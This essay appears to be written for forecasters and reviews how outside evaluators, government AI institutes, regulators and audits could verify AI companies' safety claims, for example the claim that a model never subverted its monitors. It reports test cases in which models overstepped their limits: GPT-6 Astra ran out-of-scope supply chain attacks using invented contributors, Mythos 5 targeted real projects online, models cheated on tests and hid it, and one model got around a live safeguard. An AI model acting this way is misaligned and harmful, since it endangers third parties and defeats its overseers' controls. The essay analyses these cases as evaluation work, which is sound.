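Selection can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. In a hypothetical example, if a company starts with equal numbers of strict and lenient evaluators and each year invites back 90% of the lenient ones and 60% of the strict ones, about 77% of those remaining after three years will be lenient, even though no evaluator has become more lenient. A question with a distant resolution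 date should therefore name a particular evaluator, because "the company's embedded evaluator" could by then be someone more lenient.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information is too sensitive to publish, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also wants them to be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company.

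Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This is more specific than "employee-like access", since some employees, such as sales staff, presumably can't read the training logs. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

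The embedded evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share details when there is a strong enough reason. The fear is plausible, since METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Within METR, researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

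Excluding the architecture could matter for some alignment claims. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, evaluators would want to know that before deciding whether its chain of thought reliably showed its plans.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the hidden text. A finding on whether a model tried to disable its monitor would presumably count as a finding about an incident, so these terms suit the subversion question well. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently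 become more open.

Not every evaluator at Anthropic gets METR's terms. The company is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- The second tier brings more information and the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators can dispute in public.
- METR is in the third, which combines employee-like access with similar publication rights to the second.

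SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after that review. This may be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but SecureBio is writing about the company that will decide whether to expand its access and rights. If a question is resolved by "an embedded evaluator at Anthropic", that evaluator could be free to publish or could need permission, so the criteria should name the tier or the organisation.

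### What inside access has added so far

METR's November reports on the speed of research at Anthropic came from an earlier arrangement. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish described that work as separate from the embedded programme. But METR had access similar to an embedded team's, including internal data and staff interviews over 11 weeks, so the reports are a fair guide to what such a team might produce.

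METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which no outsider could have done. Drawing on other internal data as well, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was weeks away from a planned share listing at the time and had the right to redact non-public information from METR's reports. The criticism still appeared, which is modest evidence that Anthropic will let evaluators publish an unwelcome finding.

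Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence, which it said was "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

Access didn't remove all the uncertainty either. The Indian Express reports that METR estimated progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Even after 11 weeks with the company's private data, METR couldn't be confident either way about whether the rate had doubled. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. The criteria for a question like this should specify how it resolves if the threshold lies inside the interval, for instance by using the central estimate.

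### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, divides the work among four organisations, each with its own brief. Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with those of METR's team at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have them | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems and flagged behaviours |
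| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved; assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property; internal Slack |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
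| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo is to publish two reports, but can use what staff tell it only under the conditions described below |
| Duration | Ongoing since October 2026 | Four months |

METR and Apollo each have a team of six, but METR's team can browse, while Apollo's receives material that OpenAI has selected. The flagged behaviours on the list that Mowshowitz quotes could be enough for Apollo to confirm that a model had attempted subversion. They would be poor evidence that no model had, because the list doesn't mention the unflagged logs.

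METR also has an agreement with OpenAI, on narrower terms than its agreement with Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run, and will decide for itself what to look for. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for such assessments. The two have also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors a second time, following a recent exercise in which METR tried to find the monitors' weaknesses.

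Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs in the later stages of training and suggest what they miss. Mother Jones reports that Transluce has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire's brief is the vaguest and the least like an assessment. Its researchers will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that its client has tried to buy is still an awkward choice of resolver.

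Of the four, only Apollo is assigned to find out whether models have already attempted subversion in internal use, so anyone writing a question on that claim has one embedded assessor to rely on. If the four months began with the announcement, they will end in mid-March 2027, and the reports may come later. One report will cover training incentives, and the other will cover tests, internal use and whether subversive reasoning would be detectable. Apollo has said it will list any questions it couldn't assess, so the resolution criteria need to cover the possibility that internal use is one of them.

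### Attestation

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told an Apollo assessor that a model switched off its monitor in March, Apollo could not publish that on the engineer's word alone.

So Apollo can do one of three things:

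1. It can look for the event in the records it has access to. If it finds the log, it can publish the finding as its own, subject to redaction of confidential details.
2. It can ask OpenAI to attest that the event took place, and publish the attestation.
3. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule has a decent justification. Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and talk about systems they have never worked on, so a company has a fair interest in checking a claim before it is published under a respected name.

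But the rule gives OpenAI some control over which testimony the public hears. The company will readily attest that its monitors cover a particular system, and will be much slower to attest that one of them failed. The attested facts in the final report will therefore lean towards reassuring ones, even if all of them are true. If the engineer's story is accurate but Apollo did not receive the relevant log, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to attest to it.

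A forecaster should treat an attested fact as a statement by the company. It deserves somewhat more trust than an ordinary press release because OpenAI has to answer a specific question, in writing, from someone who may already have heard a different account. Earlier, when METR pressed Anthropic on whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, Anthropic looked again and changed its answer. Attestations also leave a record that a regulator could later compare with the logs.

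A refusal is harder to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the story is true and embarrassing, because confirming it would expose an unreleased product, or because nobody could find out in time. A resolver therefore shouldn't answer YES based on a refusal alone. Apollo's permission to report refusals is still valuable, since companies could remove some details from METR's public risk report without any notice.

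The criteria could distinguish claims by how the assessor knows them. "Apollo reports that it found no attempts in logs it examined itself" and "OpenAI attests that there were no attempts" might both appear in the same report, but only the first is based on an outsider's examination of the evidence.

### Altman's pledge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Most criticism of the November programme compares it with that promise. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complained about the lack of access to Slack and said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

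The rule about unapproved employees is a more serious problem for a resolver. According to Boise State Public Radio, if such an employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who has seen a model misbehave and fears for their job is unlikely to accept those terms. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would solve this problem if staff trusted that the interviews were private.

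OpenAI has replied to some of these points. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote on X that assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, with a focus on what matters most for assessing key safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally.

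These are fair answers to the charge that the programme is useless, but they don't show that it is what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do it. He accepts that it may satisfy the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies pledged to work with outside assessors, but he doesn't think it keeps Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning that promise.

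Three employees who worked on safety at OpenAI also said, after the company fired them, that they were worried it was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's statement "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Boise State Public Radio doesn't say why OpenAI fired them, and people who have just lost their jobs may have a grievance. But Korbak was unusually well placed to know how the company treats outside investigators. The reason for the dismissals matters because embedded evaluators depend on staff to explain logs and mention datasets that aren't on the list. If employees come to believe, even mistakenly, that helping outsiders is bad for their careers, evaluators will learn less and report fewer problems.

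Forecasters could ask about the pledge directly, with a question such as "Will OpenAI give an outside evaluator employee-like access by the end of 2027?" Without a definition of "employee-like access," this would be hard to resolve, because OpenAI could say it already has, while Korbak would disagree. Forecasters might instead ask whether an evaluator publicly confirms that it can read internal Slack and talk to any employee without OpenAI's approval, which is easier to check.

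### How much six people can read

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports reactions from security companies to METR's arrangement with Anthropic. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs would rather have the programme than not, but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

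Krell objected that evaluators with an employee's access receive the same large volume of documents as an employee and must also design their own tests. In his experience, two security auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to examine but don't get to the rest. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades.

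A rough calculation supports him. Six people working full time for four months have about 4,000 hours between them, enough to read about 4,000 long transcripts at one an hour if they did nothing else. If those transcripts were randomly chosen and all clean, the 95% upper bound on the rate of subversion would be 3 / 4,000, or roughly one attempt in every 1,300 sessions. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 at the same confidence level would take about 300,000 clean transcripts.

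The evaluators will therefore have to use AI to read most of the records, as the team at OpenAI did, and accept the errors it makes. They could measure some of those errors by planting known examples. Krell suggests that Anthropic add more embedded evaluators as its models become more capable, and that readers treat the first six evaluators' findings as pilot results.

The volume of evidence is less of an obstacle when a question is narrow. Six evaluators could find out whether a particular monitor was running on a particular system in March, or what happened in one incident that staff had already reported. They are much less likely to establish that something never happened anywhere in the company.

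### Publishing a verdict or the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three who went into OpenAI, doubts that outsiders should focus on verifying companies' safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes in a personal capacity that the claims are too vague to confirm or refute cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She would prefer that outside investigators form hypotheses, look for evidence in creative ways and publish as much of it as they can.

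She gives three reasons for publishing evidence. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough for them to copy the work. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going faster, could join the argument about safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

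That last reason partly addresses the problem of selection. If a lenient evaluator has to show its evidence, other researchers can see that it was lenient. The Hugging Face report largely met this standard, with a methods appendix and many quoted passages, though the team did not share its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the report is about as good as her own.

Cotra's argument applies less to forecasting questions, because their writers can make them precise. "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is vague as a safety claim, but a question writer can define subversion, list the systems covered and set a period. An evaluator inside the company could then check the narrower claim, even if it left out much of what worries her.

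Evidence still matters when somebody disputes the answer. Suppose Apollo reports that it found no subversion, and a former employee says publicly that there was an attempt in March. If Apollo has published its definition, the share of logs it searched and its reasons for dismissing borderline cases, a forecasting site can work out whether Apollo saw the March event and decided it wasn't subversion, or never saw it. If these details are redacted, the site can only accept Apollo's verdict or annul the question, and the forecasters will have been predicting Apollo's judgement as well as the models' behaviour.

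## Relying on government institutes and regulators

Apollo's assessors are inside OpenAI at the company's invitation and can't order it to hand over logs. A government could, if a law gave it that power. A government body also sells nothing to AI companies, and its staff can hold security clearances. Clearance matters for evidence such as a working attack on a real computer system, which a company might reasonably refuse to show to a non-profit.

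No existing public body both has all these advantages and publishes regularly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a lot but can't compel a company to do anything. Its American counterpart can test models in classified settings but has stopped publishing its assessments. The European Commission's AI Office can demand evidence and fine companies but must keep most of what they send confidential.

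| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (formerly CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreements with companies | Agreements with companies | The AI Act, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| What it may see | Unreleased models, with safety filters off in some tests; some companies' internal monitors | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Company documents; models, including source code, if it opens an evaluation |
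| What it publishes | Test results, methods and accounts of its own mistakes | No assessments of its own since mid-2026 | Little about individual models; companies' answers stay confidential |
| Speed | Often weeks after a model's release | Unknown | Probably months or years for a formal decision |

### What the UK institute can see

AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a company that disliked the arrangement could leave. It has since made agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

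AISI is best known for testing whether models can hack, but it also tests alignment. In November 2025 it published an investigation of misalignment in Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it updated its method for testing whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. Its July 2026 work is closest to Apollo's claims, because AISI staff attacked frontier developers' internal monitors to find their weak points. AISI could therefore plausibly resolve a narrow version of the detectability claim, such as whether a named monitor catches at least 90% of planted attempts, provided the developer agrees in advance to let AISI publish the figure.

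In another result from that month, AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating in its hacking tests had tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought, which counts against relying on a model's written reasoning, and they didn't reliably admit it when asked.

AISI's reports can come out after a model's release. On 1 December 2026 it published a test in which two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a well-defended simulation of a company's network (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had already been on sale for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The article also says AISI shared the findings with the prime minister before publishing them.

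The Zero Energy test shows how a clear result can still lead to a disputed resolution, though it has no bearing on alignment because AISI told the models to attack. TRT Haber reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished in 5 hours and 18 minutes, while Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours. The shorter time is probably from a single fast run. A question about whether the model would finish within ten hours could resolve either way unless its writer specified the median or the best run.

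### The test of GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026 AISI published a result relevant to alignment. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before release on a simulated hacking task, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (the filters that block hacking requests) switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that other people trust and install) on a target outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

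AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Astra then proposed attacking software that was not part of the test, wrote the malicious code and invented people to submit it. These fake contributors first submitted harmless changes to win the reviewer's trust, and others posted comments in support. Some fake accounts disputed security reviews that had correctly identified a problem.

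Whether all of this was "unsanctioned" depends partly on the instructions. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A forecaster who had bet against misconduct could argue that the model had asked for and received permission. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Anyone writing a question based on this test should therefore use the rate under the stricter instructions, or at least specify which version counts.

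The number of runs matters too. Both percentages would fit a test of 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The 95% intervals would then be roughly 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. The models' true rates would probably differ, but a question with a 25% threshold for Astra would have resolved YES even though its true rate could plausibly be below 25%.

The result settles a claim of this form: "In AISI's simulation, with cyber classifiers off, pre-release GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol." It leaves several neighbouring claims open:

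- *Subversion.* Astra deceived the reviewers of somebody else's software, which is alarming but probably outside Apollo's definition.
- *Internal use.* The test contains no record of anything Astra did at OpenAI.
- *Behaviour outside a simulation.* AISI's main caveat is that the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated. It could have attacked more freely because nobody would be hurt, or less freely because it suspected that somebody was watching. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt this outside a simulation.
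- *Failures nobody has seen before.* AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the test. It described finding new kinds of failure as an "urgent and open technical question".

The result also doesn't settle whether Astra is better aligned than Sol, and OpenAI had published evidence that it is. OpenAI's system card states that Astra is better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI ran both models on a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew 34 flags for more serious misconduct and Sol drew 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing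 and office work.

Both sets of results may be accurate. AISI gave the models a hacking task with the filters off, and OpenAI mostly tested ordinary work. But a question on which model was "better aligned" would have resolved one way from AISI's figures and the other way from OpenAI's. AISI deserves more trust as the party without a product to sell, while OpenAI's tasks look much more like the internal use that Apollo's claim concerns. (Even there the picture was mixed. Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, and in one flagged case it changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system.)

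Socket was discussing AISI's findings by 8 September, 20 days before AISI published its own post. Resolution criteria that rely on AISI should therefore state whether someone else's account of its results counts, and allow at least a month after a model's release for AISI to publish its own.

### The American centre

The American body, part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Forecasting questions that name it should add "or its successor".

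On paper, CAISI has excellent access to developers' models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, so all the big American developers take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The arrangement is voluntary, and Congress has not given the centre permanent legal standing.

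The problem is that the centre may not publish its findings. The Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that by November the centre had no permanent head and still wasn't publishing its research, and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

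The one exception came in late July, when AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. So CAISI's findings can still reach the public through AISI. This finding was favourable to American companies, perhaps by coincidence, but a forecaster can't assume that CAISI would have released an unfavourable one.

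Executive Order 14409 created a separate classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu explains that the director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. Liu objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't rely on AI companies for money, carry out the assessments.

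Outsiders know little more than this about the process. The White House finalised the wider voluntary framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, despite reaching an agreement with the group in September after a lawsuit.

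All this lowers the centre's *d*, its chance of catching and announcing misconduct. If it caught nine attempts in ten but published one finding in twenty, *d* would be 4.5%, lower than for many outsiders with far less access. The executive order's process covers cyber capabilities, and none of the centre's published work deals with whether models subvert their developers. As of early December 2026, the centre is a poor choice to resolve any question that needs a published answer.

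### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act and has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through the provider's interface or other technical means, including source code. This access could go well beyond the "appropriate" access that the Code of Practice promises to outside evaluators.

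A provider that refuses an information request from the EU's AI Office, or sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Company lawyers presumably check answers to the AI Office more carefully than blog posts, so a developer's statement to the office deserves more trust than the same statement in a system card, though outsiders may never see it.

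The AI Office's powers are poorly suited to resolving the subversion question, though. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. An unreleased model that switched off its monitor at OpenAI might therefore fall outside the Act, although the Commission could argue that the episode matters for the risk from the version OpenAI later sold. The Commission can open an evaluation only to judge a provider's compliance when documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks at European level. Its finding would most likely concern whether the company had properly assessed and reduced those risks. A company could fail that test even if no model had attempted subversion, or pass it because it handled an attempt well.

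Formal decisions will also be slow, because the Commission has to send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before fining it. A question about a fine for conduct in early 2027 should probably stay open until at least 2029.

### Reports that reach a government and stop there

The Commission issued its first binding requests in August 2026. The providers' answers may contain the evidence a forecaster wants, but the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public may learn about a request without ever seeing the answer.

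American state laws create similar private channels. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to the relevant authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's list of incidents includes one very close to Apollo's claim, in which a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So a model that openly disabled a monitor might not qualify, nor might one that deceived a monitor over something trivial.

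New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. It also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

A forecasting question can't resolve on any of these filings because the resolver can't read them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a site administrator who asked for one would get nothing. The absence of a public report wouldn't settle the question either, because the public record looks the same whether a company filed no report, filed one that the state kept private, or failed to notice the attempt. People at the company and in the state government who know the answer could also forecast on the question with a large and unfair advantage.

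A question writer can instead use a public act that a filing might lead to, such as a fine or a lawsuit. But each intermediate step makes the forecast less informative about the original claim. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a reportable attempt, a 50% chance that the company would notice and report it, and a 10% chance that the report would lead to public action by the deadline. Their forecast for the public act should then be 1%, which a reader who didn't know about these steps might find very reassuring.

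From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the AI incidents it has reviewed. Forecasters could ask whether the first report records any incident in which a model deceptively subverted its developer's controls. The report would settle this if it breaks incidents down by type. It may not, so the resolution criteria should annul the question if the office publishes only a total. The report couldn't settle a question about a specific company such as OpenAI, because it will not name companies.

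Question writers can also ask the agency in advance whether it will confirm a single fact, such as whether it received a report of a given type. An official might agree, since the answer reveals little. The resolution criteria shouldn't depend on this confirmation unless the agency has agreed to provide it.

### What governments have at stake

Public bodies don't sell AI models, but the governments that run them want things from the companies that do.

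AISI, like METR, depends on companies for access to their models. So far it has been willing to risk losing that access. Its report on Astra embarrassed OpenAI, yet OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before that model's release in November. OpenAI has also asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may be acting out of public spirit, but a company might also rather deal with a tester that cannot compel it than with a regulator that can.

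The US and British governments both have an industrial interest in AI. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race for the technology and adds, "We intend to win it." The British government is milder, but the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented AISI's trends report of December 2025 alongside promises of growth and new jobs. It praised "huge strides" in safeguards but acknowledged that testers could get around the safeguards of every system. Question writers should cite AISI's own report rather than the minister's summary.

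Governments also buy AI and may have disputes with their suppliers. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits followed. The Pentagon would have benefited if another American agency had found that Claude had subverted its developer, however honest that agency's staff were. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI was meanwhile helping the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, work out how to evaluate AI systems. An agency that has bought a model has some reason to hope that the model passes its evaluation.

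**Political direction.** The administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days as CAISI's director. The Washington Post reported that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, though he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. In October President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force that reports to him and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* notes that he has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It may bring more money, but a resolver needs to be able to publish findings the president dislikes.

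Officials have good reasons to classify the details of a cyberattack and weaker reasons to classify whether a model obeyed its instructions, but outsiders can't tell which kind of material a government is withholding. When METR reads a redacted passage, it can tell outsiders whether the missing text matters, but nobody does this for classified American assessments.

### When the institute's own test went wrong

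In the summer of 2026 AISI became involved in events that it might have to judge. Between 25 and 28 July it carried out 122 runs of two hacking challenges, and in some of them the AI agents targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and tried to win over the maintainer of a real open-source project in a supply chain attack. AISI reported that the attempts failed and that it knew of no harm.

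It is uncertain how far the models understood that their targets were real. OpenAI says AISI had named the networks the agents could attack and given them internet access for downloading tools, but had not specified what else they could do online. AISI lists this as a possible cause. OpenAI attributes two of the 19 actions to GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 17 for Mythos 5. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* confirms that Mythos 5 was responsible for most.

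If AISI had been the resolver for a question about whether Mythos 5 acted against its instructions during 2026, it would have had a reason to blame the model, while Anthropic would have had a reason to blame AISI's instructions. AISI's admission about those instructions is strong evidence, as a developer's admissions are. But the question would still need a different resolver, because AISI should not have to rule on an accident in its own laboratory.

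AISI responded well afterwards. According to CyberScoop, it noticed the problem on 28 July, when unusual data transfers left its systems through the anonymising network Tor. It published an account a week later. In October it described security changes to its testing systems and published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. OpenAI's subversion claim would be much easier to resolve if companies handled their own incidents this way.

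The count of misconduct again depended on whether the source counted actions or runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 actions, while Civil Service World reported that agents had misbehaved in 10 of the 122 runs. A question with a threshold of 15 "incidents" would have resolved YES on the first count and NO on the second.

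Mistakes in a test's set-up can also change its published result. In the Zero Energy test, AISI found that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines in front of them. AISI disclosed this alongside the result. If it had found the mistake a month later, a forecasting site might already have resolved a question using the original figures. Question writers who rely on an institute's test should therefore specify whether a later correction can reopen the question, and for how long.

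## Relying on audits

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and reported a rate of 29.2%, leaving readers to decide whether it was acceptable. An auditor instead checks a company's conduct or claims against a standard set in advance, reaches a conclusion and signs it, as accountants do with annual accounts.

An auditor has to say whether the company met the standard, which is close to the YES or NO that a forecasting site needs, though the answer won't be very informative if the standard is vague. Tests and reviews don't have to reach that kind of conclusion. METR's time horizon measures what a model can do and has no pass mark. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR could agree with one claim and be uncertain about the next.

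Brundage and colleagues want independent organisations to audit the companies that develop the most capable AI. The audits would include *verification* (confirming that a specific claim is true) and *evaluation* (measuring a company's systems and practices). The claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion calls for verification. In January 2026, outsiders were mostly doing evaluation, partly because companies had rarely made claims specific enough to verify.

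The proposal covers whole companies because an accurate audit of one model can give a misleading picture of the company. A developer runs many models, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The public model might pass while nobody examines a research agent that can edit the monitoring code. A model can also become riskier after the audit if someone connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes. Before relying on a clean audit, a resolver should check that it covers the systems in the question and hasn't lapsed.

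### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors see | What they could catch | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several model versions through queries, chain of thought, an organisation chart, the company's attestations about training | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
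| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, some training data, computing records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Sloppy safety practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in anything they didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full internals of all models, detailed logs, training data, internal safety communications, any system they ask for | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring |
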